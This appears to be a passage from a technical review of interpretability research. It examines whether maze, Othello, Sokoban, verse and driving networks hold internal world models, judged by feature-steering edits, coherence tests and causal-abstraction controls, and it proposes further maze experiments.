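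If the features split the positions between them in this way, zeroing one can remove the disc in at most a third of the positions. If they overlap, another feature may preserve the disc even where the edit has some effect. Terry's SAE seems unusually convenient because it has one nearly perfect feature for each connection, and even there activating features worked better than suppressing them. Zeroing single features in a game network will probably fail more often than it did in Terry.

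Neither score requires changing a feature, and more recent Othello work has also focused on reading representations from the network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that all of them learned similar board features. This makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one network, but it doesn't show that all seven depend on it.

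Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether the original Othello network's activity reveals that a move has broken the rules. They measured how far the residual stream moved from one turn to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

The detector compares each step with its usual length at that stage of the game and responds when steps become unusually short after a move. It gave a randomly chosen illegal move a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring step lengths in the features of the best of eight SAE types raised the figure to about 75%.

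Cao and colleagues describe a correlation and leave pushing the network towards illegal moves to future work. They cite Huben and colleagues (2024), who found only 9 of 180 board features with SAEs, and He and colleagues, who used SAE features to trace circuits without patching activations. Karvonen and colleagues' reconstruction was much better, which suggests that Huben and colleagues' low count was due more to the choice of SAE or scoring rule than to a limit of the method.

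The Othello benchmark would suit a test of SAE features well. A researcher can change a square from "yours" to "mine" or from "mine" to "yours", and the rules determine exactly which moves are legal after either edit. Each edit would have to switch off the features for one owner and switch on those for the other. A researcher could make these two changes separately to see whether the network responds more strongly to a feature appearing or disappearing.

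### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from images of the grid through reinforcement learning. Its three layers each run three times before every move, and the network carries its internal state from one move to the next.

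The state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one value per square of the level. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 by hand and identified 59 as path channels, which hold the planned movements of the boxes and the player. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Path channels therefore represent future actions, whereas Terry's connection features describe the maze as it is. The channels are part of the network itself, so the researchers didn't need an SAE to find them.

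The network builds its plan with small grids of weights called plan extension kernels. When a square has a high value in the "box right" channel, one kind of kernel raises the value of the next square to the right. Others extend the plan backwards from the targets or around a corner. Kernels for straight movement have larger weights, so the plan tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the kernels pass back along the path, erasing its last few steps and letting another route develop.

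Because they knew how the plan grows, Taufeeque and colleagues could also change it through the weights. For example, if a kernel passes on 80% of a value at each square, only about 1% remains after 20 squares. Making the weights 1.4 times as large raises the 80% to 112%, so the signal no longer fades. When the researchers scaled up the actual kernels by this factor, a network trained only on 10×10 grids solved a 40×40 level. One level is weak evidence of better planning in general, but it supports their account of the kernels.

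In their suppression experiment, the researchers set the stored values of some channels to zero at each step, leaving only what the network could recompute from the image. Zeroing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while zeroing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also zeroed 37 randomly chosen path channels. This reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the reduction from zeroing the same number of other channels.

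This shows that the network needs the path channels to solve levels. But the test is looser than the one for mazes, because any disruption can make the network fail a level. The researchers ran a more specific test on 10,000 moves, in which they rewrote channels to make the network take a different action.

| What they edited | Network took the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, shared by all squares | 99.7% |
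| Channels for the next action, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe directions for player movement | 20.7% |

The next-action channels have the highest scores but provide the weakest evidence of planning. They feed almost directly into the choice of move, so editing them is much like editing the output. The box-movement channels provide better evidence because the network has to translate the plan into an action. Editing channels instead of probe directions raises the score only modestly for box movement, but much more for the player's own movement.

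The low score for player-movement channels is partly due to the choice of test cases. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, these channels affect the action only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where the player was pushing one. Maze tests have the same problem if they include pairs of cells for which the added connection can't change the route.

All these scores concern the next action. A more demanding test would edit the plan several squares ahead and check whether the box later turned there, which would match the maze test with a distant door. The scores also don't compare the edited state with the network's state in a level whose walls require the new move. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks with different random starting weights, while Spies and colleagues had only one network of each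 kind.

### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied a similar test to verse. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a couplet and wrote the second. Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", which also fits the rhyme. When they injected features for "green", the line ended in "green". Like Birardi and Paulo's edits, these interventions used transcoder features, not SAE features.

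The edit came several words before the word it was meant to change, much like a maze edit at a door some steps from the origin. If it had only made "green" more likely as the next word, the model would not have written a sensible line leading up to it. The result is good evidence that the model prepares the end of a line in advance, at least in couplets like these.

Suppression counted as successful if the model produced any other suitable ending, whereas injection had to produce one particular word. As in Birardi and Paulo's experiment, this difference makes suppression look easier, so a fair comparison would need to specify the expected word in both cases.

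"Green" also doesn't rhyme with the first line, so the edit created a plan that the prompt was very unlikely to produce. A natural comparison would replace the first line with one that rhymes with "green" and record the model's state at the line break. If the injected features produced a similar state at that point and a similar second line, the edit would resemble an ordinary plan. If they produced only the same last word, the model might be responding to a strong push towards that word.

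### Steering a driving planner

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the maze method because it edits SAE features in a network that plans routes. The planner receives an image from a front-facing camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It combines these into one vector of 384 numbers, which passes through four transformer blocks. It then uses the result to generate 50 candidate paths for the next five seconds, estimates how far each is from the path a human driver would take, and chooses the one with the lowest estimate.

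The SAE for the last block has 384 features, as many as the vector has dimensions, and allows 24 to be active at a time. The maze SAEs, by contrast, have four times as many features as dimensions. When the researchers grouped features that tended to be active together, the groups matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. This match is weak evidence that the planner has a model of the road, because the instruction is one of its inputs.

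Measuring how the features change with the image is a better test of what they contain. Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images with every combination of three instructions and two standard driving histories. The image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for about 33% of the variation in the features. The planner does use the image, but the other two thirds of the variation came from the instruction and the car's motion.

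To steer the planner, they raised one feature at a time:

$$z' = \max(0,\ z + \alpha s), \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 2\}$$

The scale $s$ is usually the standard deviation of the feature's value in scenes where it is active. They decoded the edited features back into a vector and passed it to the rest of the planner, so the edit discarded the SAE error, as in the maze study. For each feature, they used the 64 scenes where it was naturally strongest. These were the clearest results:

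| Planner output | Feature | Average change at the largest dose, in standard deviations | Scenes with a consistent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 137 | +0.72 | 100% |
| Sideways movement | 326 | +0.43 | 95% |
| Curvature of the path | 118 | +0.47 | 64% |
| Gap between the two best scores | 228 | +3.03 | 83% |
| Spread of the candidate paths | 250 | +0.65 | 100% |

These effects usually grow with the dose and point the same way in most scenes. But the table shows only the best feature for each output out of 340 that were ever active, and the researchers selected these features by their effects in the same scenes, so the effects would probably be somewhat smaller in new scenes. Most features did much less. Only 68 of the 340 scored above 0.1 on the overall control score, which combines the size, regularity and selectivity of an effect. The curvature feature, whose effect was consistent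 in fewer than two thirds of scenes, scored 0.11. The researchers report no random-feature control, which would show how much of the planner's response is specific to the chosen feature.

The edit also differs from activation in a maze because it strengthens a feature that is already strong. If a feature averages 2 when active, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and has a value of 4 in one of the chosen scenes, the largest dose raises it to 5.6. The result shows how the planner responds to an exaggerated signal. Raising the feature in scenes where it is absent would match the maze experiment more closely.

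Gagvani and colleagues tested only increases because, they say, SAE features can't be negative. That doesn't rule out decreases, since a feature with an activation of 4 can be lowered to zero, and their formula allows it. They already had ideal scenes for testing decreases. If lowering feature 137 reduced braking as reliably as raising it increased braking, the planner would lack the asymmetry that Spies and colleagues found in Terry.

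Their comparison with changed inputs is more valuable. They used an image editor to turn green traffic lights red, or to add stop signs and pedestrians, while leaving the car's motion and the instruction unchanged. The planner often responded appropriately, for instance by stopping at the new red light. For the features that responded most to these changes, they then compared how much the changed image raised or lowered the feature with how much raising the feature by hand increased braking.

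The signs agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so each measure explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. The researchers acknowledge that some features respond to the image without much effect on braking. Imperfect images may also have weakened the correlation, because in some the editor deleted parked cars or put a pedestrian where the car was never going to drive. The correlation could also be weak because a red light changes many features together, while the experiment raised them one by one.

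An interchange intervention would avoid that last problem. The researchers could run the planner on the original image but insert the feature values from the image with the red light, first for the most responsive feature, then for the top five, then for all 384. Comparing the braking at each stage with the braking for the red-light image would show how many features the planner needs to respond normally. They could test suppression the same way, using the 95 images in which they turned a red light green.

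Agreement was similarly loose in ordinary scenes. Features that were more active during heavy braking tended to increase braking when raised, but the sign of the correlation matched the sign of the effect for only 56.7% of features. For curvature, the signs matched for 40.3%, which is worse than chance. A researcher who labelled a feature "sharp turn" from the scenes where it was active would often be wrong about its effect. In Terry, features' activity and effects agree much better, probably because a maze connection is simpler to represent than a reason to turn the wheel.

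In these tests, the researchers compared planned paths on recorded scenes, and the planner never drove the car. They therefore could not tell whether a small change in braking would grow, fade or cause a collision once the car had moved and its camera captured new images. By contrast, a maze network receives its own earlier steps as input while it generates a path, so an error in one step can affect the next.

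### Which maze findings recur

| Network | What researchers edited | Score | Both directions? | Compared with a changed input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | SAE features | Path through the edited maze | Yes, with unequal edits | No |
| Othello | Probe directions | Legal moves on the edited board | Partly: flipping and erasing discs | No |
| Sokoban | Whole channels | Next action, or levels solved | Yes, with different scores | No |
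| Driving | SAE features | Change in braking, steering and similar outputs | No, increases only | Yes, with edited images |

The clearest recurring finding is that an edit can produce a specific new behaviour, not only disrupt the old one. Edits to probe directions in Othello, channels in Sokoban and transcoder features in verse all show this. The evidence from SAE features in driving is weaker because the planner has no single correct response to a raised feature. The Othello results also confirm that a network can respond correctly to an internal state that its usual inputs never produce. The Othello network is much more reliable at this than Stan, which suggests that Stan's 35% reflects the particular network or edit more than a general limit.

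Probe directions failed in earlier maze networks but worked in Othello and Sokoban. In Othello, linear directions worked about as well as any other method, provided the probe was trained to label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In Sokoban, editing with the probe directions for boxes worked nearly as well as editing the channels themselves. The maze experiments may have used labels, positions or layers that didn't suit their networks. These results weaken the case for SAEs as the only practical way to edit a network's map, though an SAE can still help when nobody knows which labels to try.

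None of these cases tests whether switching a feature on works better than switching it off under equal conditions. The closest evidence is mixed. Erasing an Othello disc worked better than flipping one, subtracting "just flipped" worked less well, and in the language-model experiment by Zeng and colleagues, amplifying helpful features worked as well as suppressing harmful ones. Until someone runs matched edits in several networks, the asymmetry remains a finding about Terry alone, and quite possibly a result of how Spies and colleagues edited it.

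The Othello experiments suggest a simple way to investigate why suppressing a connection works less well than activating it. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers to change the predictions, whereas Spies and colleagues edited Terry after only one. A researcher could estimate a connection's direction at every layer, from the average difference between semicolons with and without it, and remove that difference at each layer. If suppression then worked as well as activation, the later layers had probably been restoring the connection from the text.

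## What successful steering shows about a world model

When researchers switch on a connection feature in Terry, the network often takes the correct path for the edited maze. The strength of this evidence depends on the claim being tested. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Status in the maze networks |
|---|---|---|
| The feature affects the path | Editing it does more than editing a random feature by the same amount | Supported for many connections, though without the random-feature control |
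| The feature stands for one particular connection | The path fits that connection's edited maze and no other | Supported for many connections, though nobody has tried every feature against every edited maze |
| The features together form a usable map | Edits combine, and one edited maze explains the routes between all pairs of cells | Partly supported: the connections have features, but researchers edited them one at a time |
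| The network searches the map to find its route | An account of the later layers that predicts what happens when researchers change an intermediate step | Unknown |

Spies and colleagues conclude that the networks' representations act as world models. Under their definition, a representation is a world model if it affects the output and preserves as much of the maze's structure as the task requires, so the network doesn't have to search. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a set of connection features counts as a world model if later layers use it one piece at a time.

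### The case for a map

The specific effects of the edits are the best evidence that the transformer has an internal map of the maze. An edit can make it produce the whole correct path through a maze with exactly one extra connection, which would be unlikely if the edit only damaged the model's computation.

The features also can't be part of a plan for a particular route, because the origin and target come after the list. To solve the maze, the network has to keep any connection that might be on the path.

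The attention analysis and the SAE also identified the same features, most clearly in Stan. When given an extra connection, Stan succeeded in 35% of cases, which suggests that its later layers can use a connection that the first layer never supplied.

Together, these results make it unlikely that the features are only a by-product of reading the text. They do not show how the network works out a route from the connections.

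### Correct paths from local rules

A network can produce the edited maze's path without planning. For example, a solver could step through an open connection if it leads closer to the target, and otherwise keep going without turning back. In the six-cell maze used earlier, this solver follows the U from (0,0) to (1,0) in five steps. If someone adds (0,1) ↔ (1,1), the solver moves from (0,1) to (1,1), because that cell is closer to the target, and takes the new three-step path. It passes the intervention test even though the only connections it checks are those of its current cell.

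Terry must do more than the simple solver, because it solves the great majority of its mazes, whereas the simple solver would step left into a dead end on the way from (0,1) to (1,0) in the original maze. The solver could avoid dead ends with a second local rule that repeatedly removes from consideration any cell with only one open connection, unless it is the origin or the target. In a maze without loops, enough repetitions leave only the correct path. When an edit adds a loop, both routes remain, and the solver can use the first rule to choose between them.

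Both rules use the connections, so editing a connection feature would also steer a network that followed either one. The rules therefore challenge the claim that the network searches much more than the claim that it has a map. The objection is more serious if a network has hundreds of rules that each cover only some cases, because an edit could then work in one maze and fail in the next.

The Othello network from the previous section seems to work this way. In 2024, researchers examined its neurons and attention heads and concluded that it probably relies on a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules for small parts of the board. For example, when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 hold discs, one rule shifts the network's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards one owner. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the estimate.

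The researchers also looked for neurons that detect the lines of discs that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the eight layers detected 75% of them almost perfectly. But each neuron had little influence. Switching one off in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move its pattern makes legal by 1.5% on average, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single short algorithm.

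A network can rely on many partial rules and still respond almost perfectly to edits of its board representation, as OthelloGPT does. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, replicated these edits using simple probe directions.

Defenders of the world-model reading can reasonably reply that rules that read a shared board are still using a board. The transformer architecture may also leave few alternatives to such rules. A layer can read earlier positions only as they stood before that layer, so the network can't take the finished board from the previous move and update it, and must recompute much of the board from partial results. The same limit applies to Terry, which has only five layers after the connection features to choose each next cell.

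### Whether the outputs fit one map

Another way to look for a world model is to check whether all of a network's outputs fit the same world, without examining its internals. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "East". The input never included the street map itself.

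Their first test uses pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. From there on, the same continuations should be possible. If $q(s)$ is the true state after the sequence $s$, and $L(s)$ is the set of continuations that the model accepts, then

$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L(s_1) = L(s_2).$$

The second test compares pairs of routes that lead to different states, using the shortest continuations that are valid from one state but not the other. Precision and recall measure how well the model's distinctions match the real ones.

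| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the location | Same state, same continuations | Different states: precision | Different states: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks score very well in the first two columns. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Random mistakes don't explain this, because true routes with artificial errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

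The incoherence left the shortest-path network unable to handle detours reliably. It completed 99% of its routes when it chose every turn itself, but 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, and fewer than 10% when they replaced 10%.

The scores depend on the threshold for accepting a continuation. In the table, a continuation is accepted only if every token has a probability of at least 1%. With a threshold of 0.01%, the random-walk network looks much more coherent, scoring 0.79 on the first test while keeping almost perfect scores on the second. The shortest-path network does badly on the second test at every threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that uses adversarial sequences and avoids such thresholds.

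The Othello results are the most relevant to steering. The network trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on the first test and at least 0.99 on both parts of the second. A network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on the first test and 0.65 and 0.27 on the two parts of the second. So the network whose internal board representation researchers had successfully edited also behaved coherently, even though its computation looks like a collection of separate rules. Testing whether a network has a consistent world model requires different experiments from finding out how it computes with that model.

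Manhattan is also a harder case than a maze. The Manhattan networks had to learn one fixed map from example routes and keep track of their own location. Stan and Terry receive the map with every input, and each path token names the current cell, so any failures they have may be quite different. A researcher could adapt the first test by shuffling a maze's list of connections, since every order describes the same maze and should give the same path.

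### Whether a new task makes use of the map

A network with a good map might be expected to rely on it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with an inductive-bias probe. For Othello, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on a small sample of games with these labels. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If $\hat m_D$ is the network after training on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the board after the moves $x$, the first measure is

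$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big).$$

The first metric is high if games that reach the same board get the same label. The second, D-IB, is the probability that games with different boards get different labels. In the published results for transformers, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is uninformative.

| Task | Network before fine-tuning | Same state treated alike | Different states kept apart |
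|---|---|---|---|
| Moving along a line of five positions | Random weights | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Moving along a line of five positions | Trained to predict moves | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello | Random weights | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello | Trained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at distinguishing different ones. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, which probably explains this result. When the researchers fine-tuned another network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

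The researchers also trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces and fitted a formula to its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. The five formulas were all different, and none matched Newton's law. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, distances and velocities.

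These results are strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a reusable model of the world. They are weaker evidence that a network doesn't use an internal map for its original task, because it could use a map of the board to choose moves without relying on it for random labels. The Othello networks may also have been less capable than the one in the editing studies. The paper gives their rate of legal moves as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, whereas the top prediction of the network in the editing studies was almost never illegal.

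Under Spies and colleagues' definition, a board representation that keeps only the information needed to determine legal moves might still count as a world model. The equivalent shortcut in a maze would be to represent only what the current route requires. Terry can't do this while processing the list of connections, because the origin and target come later, but it could do so afterwards. Edits at the semicolons therefore test an earlier and probably fuller representation than the one Terry uses to generate its path.

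### When causal tests become too easy

Maze and Othello edits are simple cases of testing a causal abstraction. In the general method, a researcher specifies an algorithm and a function that maps the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then changes a variable and translates the result back into an internal state. The intervention succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm predicts, and the proportion of interventions that succeed is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

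*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that this test is uninformative if any translating function is allowed. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network has a different internal state for every maze. A complicated enough function could identify the maze from the state, add a connection, and return the state for the new maze. The network would then write the correct path, but the function, rather than the network, would have represented the change. The paper reports accuracy above 80% with non-linear functions, even in networks with random weights. Grant and colleagues note that the underlying result depends on several assumptions, including a sufficiently powerful function.

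The maze edits leave much less room for this. The SAE learned its directions by reconstructing activity, without any information about edited paths, and switching on a feature moves the state in a straight line. The main choice left to the researchers was which of 2,048 features to use for each connection, equivalent to 11 yes-or-no decisions. They based that choice on the features' activity, before seeing whether the edits worked. The result would be weaker if they had tried many features and kept whichever gave the best path.

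A method restricted to straight lines can miss part of a network's map, because the network might store that part in a way that no single direction captures. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the map doesn't exist. Very flexible functions create the other half of the dilemma in the paper's title, because with them the method can find a map in any network, even one that has none.

### A test with known hidden states

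Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tried to establish when an apparent internal state is real, using sequences he had generated from known hidden states. A hidden Markov model moved between four states with fixed probabilities and produced one of six symbols at each step. The symbols revealed the state fairly well in an easy version, less well in a medium one and barely at all in a hard one. X trained five small transformers on each version, and all came close to the best possible predictions.

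He sorted the networks' internal activity into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and used new sequences to check whether the clusters followed the right transition probabilities. He then intervened in two ways. First, he replaced the activity at a position with activity from another sequence, from the same cluster or a different one. Second, he inserted a cluster's average activity and compared the output with the correct output for the matching hidden state. All values in the table are KL divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are and equal zero if they match.

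| Measurement | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in transitions, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Error in transitions, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Error in transitions, shuffled clusters | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Output change, activity from the same cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Output change, activity from a different cluster | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
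| Distance from the correct output, no edit | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Distance from the correct output, right cluster's average | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Distance from the correct output, wrong cluster's average | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy version, an untrained network had almost the same transition structure as a trained one, so finding orderly states in a network doesn't show that it learned them. Only the medium version gave both clear evidence that training had an effect and interventions that worked as expected.

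In the hard version, steering can appear to work even when the wrong content is inserted. Inserting the right cluster's average brought the output 43% closer to the target, and inserting the wrong cluster's average brought it 42% closer. The maze study lacks the equivalent control, which would be switching on another connection's feature.

X also tried an SAE, but transition errors rose slightly, to 0.117, in the easy version and further, to 0.258 and 0.416, in the others. X trained a single small SAE for only two passes through the data, so this is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The networks were also tiny, the clustering method was given the number of states, four, in advance, and X intervened at only one layer and position.

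Two of his controls would be easy to repeat with mazes. A researcher could train an SAE on an untrained copy of Terry and check whether decision trees still find a feature for each connection. The researcher could also exchange the vectors at two semicolons from different mazes. The path should stay the same if both semicolons end the entry for the same connection, but if they end entries for different connections, it should change whenever the connection matters to the route. Like X's exchanges, this test uses only activity that the network produces naturally.

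### Language models on grid mazes

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested four commercial language models, not planning transformers, so its results don't settle whether planning transformers build maps of mazes. The researchers gave the models 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9, either as a list of connections or as a grid of characters. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes as lists and 34% as grids, and 80% and 16% of the 7×7 mazes, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 5×5 lists without those instructions and 78% with them. Unlike Gemini, GPT-5-mini was about equally accurate on 5×5 mazes in both formats.

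The researchers conclude that language models don't form robust spatial world models. Their results show that success depends heavily on format and prompt, but some of the gap may come from the test. A solution had to match the reference path exactly, even though these mazes have loops and can have several shortest paths. In the paper's sample grid, walls also cut the target off completely. This may only be a mistake in the illustration, but it is a reason to check the grids before trusting the low scores.

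In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. Both results concern behaviour, and the maze researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine internal representations. A language model could contain a good map but fail to use it under some prompts.

None of this is evidence for or against a map in Stan or Terry. They learned only from mazes, in one format, and write a path without first reasoning in text. Sensitivity to format would mean little in a network that has seen only one. In the paper's closest comparison, an appendix experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a T5 language model on 8,000 mazes. After training on 5×5 mazes, it solved 81% of new 5×5 mazes but only 25% of 7×7 mazes. This result doesn't show whether it had a map, since Stan also fails on longer lists but can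 still use an added connection feature.

### Tests that would separate the readings

A maze with nine cells is enough to show how a shared map, a set of partial rules and a real search would differ. Its eight connections form a single winding path:

```
(0,0) — (0,1) — (0,2)
                  |
(1,0) — (1,1) — (1,2)
  |
(2,0) — (2,1) — (2,2)
```

The first test is to edit several connections at once. From (0,0) to (2,2), two added connections give four different correct paths:

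| Added connections | Correct path | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | All nine cells in order | 8 |
| (0,1) ↔ (1,1) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (2,2) | 6 |
| (1,1) ↔ (2,1) | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) | 6 |
| Both | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) | 4 |

If the features form a map, switching on both features should give the four-step path. If each edit works alone in 80% of mazes and their failures are independent, both should work together in 64%. A much lower rate would suggest that the edits interfere or that the network handles only one change at a time. The researcher should keep the combined strength of the edits moderate, because switching on two features at every semicolon pushes the network even further from its natural states than switching on one.

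The next test is to keep the edit fixed and change the origin and target. The list's internal states don't depend on the origin and target that follow it, so a researcher can easily request many routes using the same edited list. In the nine-cell maze, adding (0,1) ↔ (1,1) should shorten the route for 10 of the 36 pairs of cells, create a tie between the old route and a new one for 7, and leave the old route as the best for the other 19.

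If all 10 shortened routes depend on one shared representation of the connection, they should change together. An average success rate may not show whether they do. An edit could average 60% by changing all 10 routes in 60% of mazes, or by changing about 6 random routes in every maze. If each route had an independent 60% chance of changing, all 10 would change in only 0.6% of mazes. Some routes may fail to change even if Terry has a map, since Terry may plan some routes less reliably than others. A fair baseline is how often the same routes change when the connection is in the text.

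Passing all of these tests would be good evidence for a map, but the local rules described earlier could still be choosing the route. To test for search, a researcher needs a case in which the better route starts by moving away from the target. Adding the connection (0,0) ↔ (1,0) to the nine-cell maze creates such a case. From (0,1) to (2,2), the old route starts right, towards the target, and takes seven steps, while the new one starts left and takes five. A solver that picks the cell closer to the target would stay on the old route, but one that compares whole routes would turn left.

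Consistent success in such cases would show that the network looks ahead, but not how it does so. To learn how, researchers would have to find the intermediate steps in the later layers, such as marks on dead ends or distances from the target, and change them without changing the connections. The Sokoban study did something close to this when it identified and altered the weights that extend a plan from one square to the next. In Terry, researchers could start by marking an open corridor as a dead end, with every connection in the map intact, and checking whether the network avoids it.
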